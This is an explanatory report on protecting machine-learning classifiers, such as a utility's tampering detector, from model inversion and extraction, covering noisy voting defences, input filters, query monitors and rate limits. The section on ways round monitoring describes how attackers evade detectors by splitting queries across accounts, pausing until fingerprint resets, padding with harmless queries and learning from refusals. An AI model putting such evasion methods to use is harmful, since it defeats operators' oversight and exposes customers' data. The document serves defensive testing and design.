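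The copies are a random sample, so the vote estimates can be wrong. The company chooses an acceptable failure probability, α. Suppose an attacker sees the label and knows that the input was one of two possibilities within R of each other. *Robust Privacy* proves that the attacker can identify the right one with a probability of at most 50% + α/2. If α is 1%, that limit is 50.5%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

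#### Hiding a person's age

The first experiment used 100,000 health-insurance records and a classifier that labels people as high-risk or not. The attacker knows everything about a high-risk person except their age. The attacker submits the record with different ages to find the youngest one that still produces the "high-risk" label. The person's age could then be anything from that age to 60, the upper limit the researchers set.

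A wider range means the attacker knows less. The table shows results with 5,000 noisy copies per query. The researchers put the records' fields on a common scale before adding noise, so σ is measured on that scale, not in years.

| Noise (σ) | Classifier accuracy | Median range of possible ages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 23.5 years |
| 0.1 | 99.86% | 23.4 years |
| 0.6 | 92.86% | 27.7 years |
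| 1.0 | 84.21% | 30.0 years |

The strongest setting widened the range by about six and a half years and reduced accuracy by nearly 16 percentage points. The classifier also returned no answer for 3.6% of queries at that setting, because the votes were too close to certify.

A certificate alone is poor evidence of added protection. At the weakest setting, the median certified radius was 4.97, apparently in years of age, yet the attacker's range was no wider than without the defence. For most people, the original classifier already gave the same label across several neighbouring ages, so almost all the uncertainty reflected in the certificate existed without the defence.

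The method also suits a continuous field such as age better than a yes-or-no field. If the customer-support classifier records medical equipment as 0 or 1, the versions of a customer's record with and without the equipment are a distance of 1 apart. A radius greater than 1 would hide the difference, but only because the classifier gives both versions the same label. A correct classifier cannot give both the same label when the customer qualifies for priority support only because of that equipment.

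#### Blocking a face reconstruction

The second experiment ran BREP-MI, the label-only attack described earlier, against a model that recognises 1,000 people from CelebA. The attack targeted 100 of them, so each percentage point of attack success is one person. The protected model answered each query by taking a vote over 100 noisy copies of it.

| Noise (σ) | Recognition accuracy | Attack success |
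|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

With the vote in place, fewer of BREP-MI's small changes to a face switch the label, so the attack has less information about which direction to move in. At the highest noise level, 0.10, attack success fell to 4%. *Robust Privacy* leads with that figure but describes accuracy at that level only as "non-trivial". Accuracy had already dropped to 81.6% at 0.08, so the results at 0.05 are a fairer guide to what the method offers.

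The defence did better than two alternatives in the same test. Replacing some labels at random left attack success at 71% when accuracy was 95.4%. Training with noisy gradients, the usual method for differential privacy, left it at 44% when accuracy was 97.3%. The second comparison does little to test differential privacy as a guarantee, because the training used so little noise that ε was above three million.

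The experiment gives a utility only limited evidence, because its accuracy figures come from 1,000 photographs, one per person, and the undefended model classified all of them correctly. Smith and colleagues' ordinary CelebA model reached only 84.5% accuracy, so these photographs may have been unusually easy, or the undefended model may have been trained on them. In either case, the defence could reduce accuracy more on new photographs.

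The face test also returned the winning label without checking whether the vote was one-sided enough to certify. This was sensible, since refusals could have stopped the attack for a trivial reason, but the fall from 73% to 21% was therefore measured against one attack and does not follow from the proof. That attack used its recommended settings and was not adapted to the defence. The defence may well do worse against an adaptive attacker, given what happened to the training defences.

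*Robust Privacy* tested its method against an attacker who trains a surrogate on the labels, a threat the method was not designed to stop. As the noise increased, the surrogate became less accurate, but so did the protected model. The researchers conclude that the method hides fine detail around each query but leaves the model's overall behaviour open to copying. This is a serious gap because LOKT uses such a surrogate, and the paper's inversion test does not cover that attack.

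#### Paying for the extra computation

The model must run once per noisy copy to produce each protected answer. Using more copies makes the vote more reliable and can improve both accuracy and privacy. At a noise level of 0.08 in the face test, going from 10 copies to 100 raised accuracy from 78.3% to 81.6% and lowered attack success from 12% to 8%. The drop in attack success represents only four people, so it could be chance, though the age experiment showed the same pattern.

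A company that scores a million homes each night would need 100 million model runs a night if it used 100 copies per home. It can avoid most of these runs by using the ordinary model for the nightly scoring, where nobody outside the company chooses the inputs, and the protected model for outside queries.

### Deciding what happens to a rejected input

A filter's overall rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of input. Suppose 100,000 curves arrive in a day, including 1,000 from tampered meters, and the filter rejects 990 of the ordinary curves (1%) and 300 of the tampered ones (30%). The overall rejection rate is only 1.3%, but almost a third of the tampered curves never reach the detector. The company should therefore measure rejections separately for each class, and for groups such as homes with solar panels or heat pumps, whose curves may look unfamiliar for reasons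 unrelated to tampering.

Rejecting inputs to the network fault detector could be dangerous. A failing transformer or burst main may produce readings unlike anything in the training data. If the filter discards them as invalid, the operator could get no alarm during a real fault. Readings from the company's own sensors should still reach the classifier and the operator, with a warning that they are unusual.

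OWASP allows several responses to unusual input, including ignoring it, raising an alert and stopping the model from answering. The best choice depends on who supplied the input. The table lists suggested arrangements for the routes in the exposure inventory.

| Route | Main input control | Response to an input that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Customer app | Take readings directly from the household's meter | Score the curve and check the meter for a fault |
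| Contractor portal | Accept a case number and fetch the record internally | Refuse and log the request |
| Supplier interface | Match curves to meter records where possible, and round the readings | Refuse, log the request and pass it to the monitoring team |
| Internal batch job | Format, range and consistency checks | Keep the curve and ask staff to review it |
| Copy of the model file | None that the company can enforce | Not applicable |

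OWASP says that only a representative test can show whether anomaly detection is worthwhile, and suggests setting the threshold by the false alarms that normal use produces. False alarms measure how often the filter wrongly flags normal use, but not how far it limits attacks. To measure that, testers who know how the filter works can repeat the attribute-inference and reconstruction attacks with it in place and compare the results with those from the unfiltered classifier.

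An input filter is better judged by how much the attacker still recovers than by how many queries it rejects. If a filter rejects a share b of an attacker's queries at random, the attacker needs 1 / (1 − b) times as many to get the same number of answers. Rejecting 90% would raise the number of queries SMILE uses for one person from 3,500 to 35,000. An attacker with unlimited queries could still send them all, so the filter's value depends on whether the company limits the number of queries or notices the rejections.

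## Monitoring queries and limiting their rate

Rate limits and query monitoring add protection where input filters fall short, but they work only against an attacker who has to query the company's own classifier.

### What inversion looks like in a log

The table lists patterns to look for, each with an ordinary explanation that could cause a false alarm.

| Pattern in the log | Attack that could produce it | Ordinary explanation |
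|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of load curves that differ in one or two readings, with scores that climb | A step-by-step search for a typical "suspected tampering" curve | An empty house, whose curve hardly changes from day to day |
| One customer's record sent several times with a single field changed | Attribute inference | A clerk correcting a mistake, or an adviser checking the effect of a change in circumstances |
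| Near-copies of one curve whose label keeps switching | A label-only search near the edge of a class | A home whose usage is close to the detector's threshold |
| Thousands of unrelated curves from an account that usually sends few | Collecting answers to train a surrogate | A supplier that has just taken on new customers |

Rising scores are a useful clue even when users receive only labels, because the company still has the scores and can pass them to the monitor.

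Li and colleagues, who designed the SMILE attack, argue that a provider could easily spot the many similar faces that a search for one person generates. They did not measure this. SMILE itself would be harder to spot because most of its queries are random faces that don't resemble each other.

Attribute inference may take only two queries per customer. A utility can catch the simplest version by flagging any account that, within a week, submits two records that differ only in a sensitive field, such as medical equipment. An attacker could evade this rule by also changing a field that barely affects the score, so the rule should flag pairs with small differences in other fields too.

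### Measuring the distance between queries

Most published detectors target extraction or evasion. An early one, which Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, designed against extraction, examines each client's queries separately:

1. Measure how far each new query is from the nearest earlier query that received the same label.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that are more than three standard deviations from the average.
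3. Calculate how closely the remaining distances follow a bell curve, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Raise an alarm if the result is below a threshold.

The distances between ordinary queries tend to follow a rough bell curve. An attacker who creates each query by changing an earlier one by a fixed amount produces a spike at that distance instead.

On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries and raised no false alarms. Another attack, which began with 5,000 random images, took 5,560 queries to detect. On a road-sign classifier, PRADA missed one attack at the threshold that gave no false alarms. A stricter threshold detected it after 440 queries but raised many false alarms on series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign. Load curves from the same home on successive days could also cause false alarms.

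The false-alarm rates in this study are also easy to misread because they are per block of queries rather than per client. Juuti and colleagues divided each client's traffic into blocks of 50 queries and counted the share with at least one alarm. At an intermediate threshold on the road-sign model, the rate was 0.6%. A client who sends 3,500 queries fills 70 blocks, so if alarms were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34%.

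Later work found that PRADA does not transfer well to other attacks. According to *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defending against model stealing, PRADA suits attacks that mix real images with altered copies but is insensitive to attacks that use unaltered images from another dataset. The random faces in SMILE's opening queries resemble these unaltered images. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA on text queries to language models. Its alarms were almost useless for identifying attackers, since it flagged 51.6% of ordinary users' streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams.

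### Matching near-copies

*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that looks for near-copies among all recent queries, whichever account sent them. It is designed to catch evasion attacks that try many small changes to one image. The detector rounds the pixel values coarsely and takes every run of 20 or 50 consecutive values. It combines each run with a secret random value (a salt) and hashes the result into a code that is hard to reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint and flags a new query if more than 25 of its codes match those of an earlier query.

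In tests on four image classifiers, Blacklight detected every run of five evasion attacks, with false-alarm rates below 0.1%. It needed 2 to 7 queries on average to detect four of the attacks and 19 to 48 to detect the fifth. When it refused the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

These results may not carry over to inversion. An evasive image must resemble the original, so the attacker can hardly avoid sending near-copies. Inversion has no such requirement, and an attacker with a good generator can move between realistic inputs in larger steps.

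Blacklight would also need changes to work on load curves. A small colour image contains 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 runs of 20, and changing one value affects at most 20 of those runs. A load curve has 48 readings and only 29 runs of 20. If a reading near the middle of the day changes by enough to survive rounding, 20 of the 29 runs change and only 9, less than a third, stay the same. A detector that requires half the runs to match would therefore miss a curve that differs only in that reading.

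With runs of four readings, at least 41 of the 45 runs would stay the same. But short runs of low overnight readings would match between thousands of unrelated homes. Blacklight uses longer runs for handwritten digits because of their large black backgrounds, and a company would have to test different lengths on its own traffic to find a compromise.

#### Attackers who learn from refusals

If a detector refuses suspicious queries, the attacker can see which ones it flags. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an adaptive evasion attack that uses these refusals to work out how different the next query has to be to avoid refusal. The attack succeeded 77.63% of the time against the Blacklight detector.

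Their own detector reduced this to 4.08%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.04%. It links each new query to the most similar earlier ones, then examines the shape of the resulting network. Attack queries tend to spread out around one point, move a step and spread out again, while ordinary queries form scattered groups. An attacker can keep any two queries far enough apart to pass a simple threshold, but hiding the shape of the whole search is much harder.

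### Checking whether the scores drift

Similarity alone cannot distinguish an attack from a fixed security camera that sends almost the same picture all day. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore added a check on the scores. Their detector first collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. It then takes the class that the model predicted for the first query and tests whether that class's score in later queries depends on what came before. An attack creates such a dependence because the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers.

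The detector uses the Ljung–Box test. If the test considers only neighbouring scores, its formula is:

Q = n(n + 2) × r² / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of scores and r is the correlation between each score and the next. With 15 scores and a correlation of 0.7, Q is about 8.9. Unrelated scores would produce a value that high only about 0.3% of the time, below the detector's 2.5% threshold. With a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises to 3.3%, so the detector would not raise an alarm.

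Lee and colleagues tested five evasion attacks, mixing the attack queries with ordinary images and stills from fixed cameras. The table shows their average results with Blacklight at its recommended settings.

| Images | Blacklight, detection | Blacklight, false alarms | Lee and colleagues, detection | Lee and colleagues, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small) | 97% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
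| ImageNet (large) | 91% | 42% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's false-alarm rates are hundreds of times higher than in its own tests, mostly because of the camera stills. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because the paper defines both rates as shares of the flagged queries, so each pair should add up to 100%. In a separate, clearer test on whole sequences, the new detector raised no false alarms on 300 ordinary sequences, while Blacklight flagged all the sequences of similar images.

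On average, the new detector identified attacks within 20 queries on the small images and 45 on the large ones. If a monitor for load curves were as quick, an attacker would have at most 45 scores by the time the company blocked the account. By the earlier counting argument, that is too few rounded scores to single out an arbitrary curve, but it could be enough for an attacker with good auxiliary data.

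The score check should in principle suit inversion, because a step-by-step search works by pushing the score up. But an ordinary home's scores can drift too. As the weather gets colder, an electrically heated home may send similar curves each day with slowly changing scores, and the check could flag this as an attack. The company can avoid many of these false alarms by excluding readings that it fetched directly from its own meters.

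### Comparing traffic with normal use

Liu and colleagues designed their detector against extraction of language models, where individual queries often look innocent. It examines 1,500 queries at a time and tests whether the group as a whole differs from normal traffic. It converts each query into a list of numbers and calculates:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

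The function k measures how similar two queries are, x and x′ are distinct queries in the new group, and y and y′ are distinct queries in normal traffic. If both groups come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the total is close to zero. The total rises when the new queries resemble each other more than they resemble normal traffic.

Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal groups and caught every group made up entirely of attack queries. It caught 93.7% of groups when 10% of the queries came from an attacker, and 59.0% when 5% did. On five of the combinations, with 5% attack queries, reducing the group size from 1,500 queries to 100 lowered detection from 74.4% to 1.2%.

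The company also needs to be confident that its "normal" traffic contains no attack. The table shows Liu and colleagues' results when they mixed attack queries into the normal data.

| Attack queries in the normal data | False alarms | Detection when 5% of new queries are attacks | Detection when 10% are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
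| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

At 5%, the detector treated a mixture of ordinary and attack queries as normal, so it raised alarms on most clean traffic and missed nearly all traffic with the same mixture. A utility that sets its baseline from last year's logs could have this problem if somebody was already probing the classifier at the time.

#### A monitor for privacy attacks

*PrivMon* is more relevant to inversion because it targets privacy attacks on black-box models. It searches a live stream of queries for similar ones. It needs no cooperation from the model's owner or the hosting platform, so it might suit a classifier that a vendor runs. The paper reports that PrivMon detects a wide range of realistic privacy attacks quickly enough to be practical and reduces their success. It is therefore a good candidate for a company to test first, though load curves and account records may need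 a different measure of similarity.

### How long a rate limit delays an attack

A rate limit caps the number of queries in a given period. The delay it causes is easy to calculate:

time = queries needed / (queries allowed per account × number of accounts)

In OWASP's example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about 167 hours, or seven days, under a limit of one query a minute. A more efficient attack, with a saving like SMILE's, would need only 500 queries and could finish in about 8 hours under the same limit.

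The table compares this limit with a cap of 100 queries a day.

| Queries needed | One account, one query a minute | One account, 100 a day | Twenty accounts, 100 a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 167 hours | 100 days | 5 days |
| 3,500 | 58 hours | 35 days | 2 days |
| 500 | 8 hours | 5 days | Same day |
| 2 | 2 minutes | Same day | Same day |

An attribute-inference attack on one customer may take just two queries, so no practical rate limit will stop it. A limit can still prevent someone from repeating the attack on thousands of customers.

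A cap per account also works poorly for the supplier interface. A firm with 40,000 customers needs 40,000 queries a day to check each home once, which is more than enough for any of the attacks in the table. A limit per meter would work better. If each meter number may appear only once a day, with an allowance for corrected readings, the firm cannot submit hundreds of versions of one home's curve under the same number. It could still spread invented curves across its 40,000 meter numbers, unless the company checks the curves against real readings.

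OWASP also recommends a cap on total use, to restrict attackers who split the work between accounts. However, one attacker could use up the shared allowance and lock out everyone else. OWASP allows exceptions where a limit would interfere with safety-critical or real-time functions. The network fault detector clearly qualifies, so the company should not cap readings from its own sensors.

The UK government's code sets no figure for API rate limits. The company can start from each route's normal peak query rate and then calculate how long the attacks in its own tests would take at that rate. If they would take a few hours, the limit gives staff little time to respond to an alarm.

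A limit can also depend on what the user asks. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, describes a defence by Dziedzic and colleagues that requires users to put in more effort to query hard examples. This slows an attacker who seeks out informative inputs without slowing most routine queries. But the tampering detector's hard examples may include the suspicious homes that legitimate users most need to check.

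### How many alarms are real

Suppose 2,000 accounts use the classifier each day, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. That produces 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If one account attacks during the year and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching it, the expected number of real alarms is 0.9. The share of alarms that are real is therefore:

0.9 / (7,300 + 0.9) = 0.012%

Staff would investigate about 8,100 alarms for each real one. At 20 minutes each, a year's alarms would take more than 2,400 hours, more than one full-time employee could handle. People who see only false alarms for months are also likely to dismiss the real one.

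| Accounts wrongly flagged each day | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,300 | 0.012% |
| 0.1% | 730 | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 73 | 1.2% |

Raising detection from 90% to 100% would barely change the last column. Reducing false alarms matters much more, and the company can do this partly by monitoring fewer accounts. If most users can submit only a case number, they cannot send invented curves, so the search detector need not cover their accounts. With only 40 accounts monitored, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 146 false alarms a year instead of 7,300.

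Published rates cannot go directly into this calculation because they use different units. Juuti and colleagues counted blocks of 50 queries, Liu and colleagues counted groups of 1,500, and *Blacklight* counted single queries. Even a rate of 0.1% per query would produce 40 alarms a day from a firm that submits 40,000 curves a day. The company should convert every rate into alarms per day on its own traffic before comparing detectors.

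The response to an alarm should depend on how likely the alarm is to be false. Suspending an account on weak evidence could stop a contractor from working. *Blacklight* recommends refusing only the flagged queries, which does little harm to an ordinary user, although refusals help an adaptive attacker. OWASP's other options include slowing the account down, adding noise to the answers it receives and asking staff to investigate. An account with one weak alarm could receive labels instead of scores until someone has reviewed it.

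### Ways round monitoring and limits

NIST (2025) lists limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones among the defences against extraction, but warns that "motivated and well-resourced attackers" can circumvent them. The main ways of doing so also apply to inversion.

PRADA examines each client separately, so it is vulnerable to an attacker who divides a search between several accounts. Blacklight and the detector by Lee and colleagues compare queries across accounts, which helps if the near-copies are still recognisable. The company can also make extra accounts harder to obtain, for example by verifying the identity of each firm that uses the supplier interface.

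An attacker can get around a monitor by querying slowly if the monitor periodically deletes its records of past queries. Blacklight can clear its stored fingerprints once a day, so an attacker could pause after each refusal and resume after the next reset. In tests on small images, the fastest evasion attack would have taken 1,092 days at this pace. It would have taken that long because Blacklight detected near-copies of earlier queries almost immediately. A less sensitive monitor would let through many more queries between resets.

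Attackers can also send harmless queries to disguise the rest. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA would require three to ten extra queries for each useful one. They calculated this without creating the extra queries, and several simple ways of making them failed, so the real number could be higher. A rate limit helps because the extra queries count towards it. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also notes that query-pattern detectors may struggle against attackers who imitate ordinary use.

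Batch accounts provide this cover without extra effort from the attacker. If a supplier sends 40,000 genuine curves a day, 75 attack queries make up only 0.19% of its traffic. Liu and colleagues' detector missed about two-fifths of groups even when the share was 5%. At that daily rate, the attacker could still send 3,500 queries in 47 days. Comparing curves within each meter number, or within small groups of similar homes, would make attack queries a larger share of what the monitor examines.

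An attacker can train a surrogate on the classifier's answers and then search it in private, so monitoring has to catch the attacker while they are still collecting those answers. At that stage, the inputs may be varied and the scores show no upward trend. Imitating ordinary traffic while collecting answers may make the surrogate less accurate. In one test by Liu and colleagues, choosing less conspicuous queries lowered detection from 84% to 70% when attacks made up 5% of traffic, and lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

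### Personal data in the query log

A query log that stores inputs can become a second customer database, and anyone who steals it can read the data without inverting the model. If a company scores a million homes every night and keeps the inputs for 90 days, the log holds 90 million load curves, each with its tampering score. A log for the customer-support classifier would hold details of customers' illnesses and debts.

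The company can reduce this risk by recording only what the monitor needs. For the nightly batch job, that may be the time, the model version and the number of homes scored, since the curves already exist elsewhere. For outside queries, the monitor needs the account, the route, the score and some way to compare inputs.

Fingerprints like Blacklight's let the company compare inputs without keeping them, but their protection depends on keeping the salt secret. If the company rounds readings to 0.1 kWh, which allows 116 values, and hashes them in runs of four, there are only about 181 million possible runs. Anyone who obtains the salt can hash them all and look up the stored hashes. Longer runs are harder to guess, but they are worse for recognising curves that differ in one reading.

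Blacklight replaces its salt whenever it clears its fingerprints. If the company deletes the old salt completely, old codes become very difficult to reverse. They also can't be compared with new queries, which helps an attacker who sends queries slowly. The company could compare full fingerprints within a week and keep only summaries for longer, such as the number of near-copies each account sent.

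Data protection law still applies to the log after hashing, as long as the company can link entries to customers. The log also records what employees and contractors do. The company should therefore set a retention period, restrict who can read the log and include it in the data protection impact assessment. OWASP recommends tamper-evident logs, which would make it harder for an insider to remove the traces of an attack.

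### Testing the monitor before relying on it

Published detection rates come mostly from images and text, so the company needs its own acceptance test. It can replay normal traffic through the monitor together with attacks recorded on an offline replica of the classifier:

1. Collect normal traffic from every route. Include busy periods, cold weather and the days when the clocks change, and check for signs of earlier probing.
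2. Set the thresholds on the earlier part of this traffic and keep the later part for the test.
3. Record attacks on the replica, including attribute inference, a step-by-step search, a search with a generator, a label-only search and the training of a surrogate.
4. Insert the attacks into the later traffic. Run each one from a single account, from several accounts, slowly, and inside a busy batch account.
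5. Report the detection rate for each version, the false alarms per day, and how much the attacker had recovered when the company blocked the account.

How soon an attacker is blocked matters more than how soon the monitor raises an alarm. If the alarm comes after 45 queries but staff take six hours to block the attacker, someone sending one query a minute gets another 360 answers.

To measure what the attacker recovered, the testers can build the best reconstruction from the answers received before the block. They then calculate how much of the attack's usual gain remained:

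gain kept = (b − m) / (b − u)

Here b is the error of the baseline guess, m is the attacker's error with monitoring, and u is the error of the same attack without monitoring. The following figures are invented and assume a baseline error of 30% and 20 runs of each attack.

| Test attack | Runs detected | Median queries answered | Average error | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | Not applicable | 3,500 | 18% | 100% |
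| Monitored, one account | 20 of 20 | 45 | 29% | 8% |
| Monitored, twenty accounts | 9 of 20 | 3,500 | 21% | 75% |

The monitor removes nearly all of the attacker's gain from searching through one account, but only a quarter of it when the attacker uses twenty accounts. The combined detection rate, 29 of 40, does not show this difference.

Small tests leave considerable uncertainty. Even if the monitor catches all 20 runs, its true detection rate could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. Thirty days of traffic from 2,000 accounts gives 60,000 daily checks. If none produces a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.005%, or one false alarm every ten days. The uncertainty is greater in practice, because one account's traffic tends to be similar from day to day.

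Replaying a recorded attack does not show how an attacker would adapt to refusals or slower responses, so the company should also let testers who know the monitor's design attack the replica live, with the monitor and rate limits switched on. It should repeat the whole test when it changes the classifier, the inputs or the thresholds, and when a large new customer changes the normal traffic pattern.
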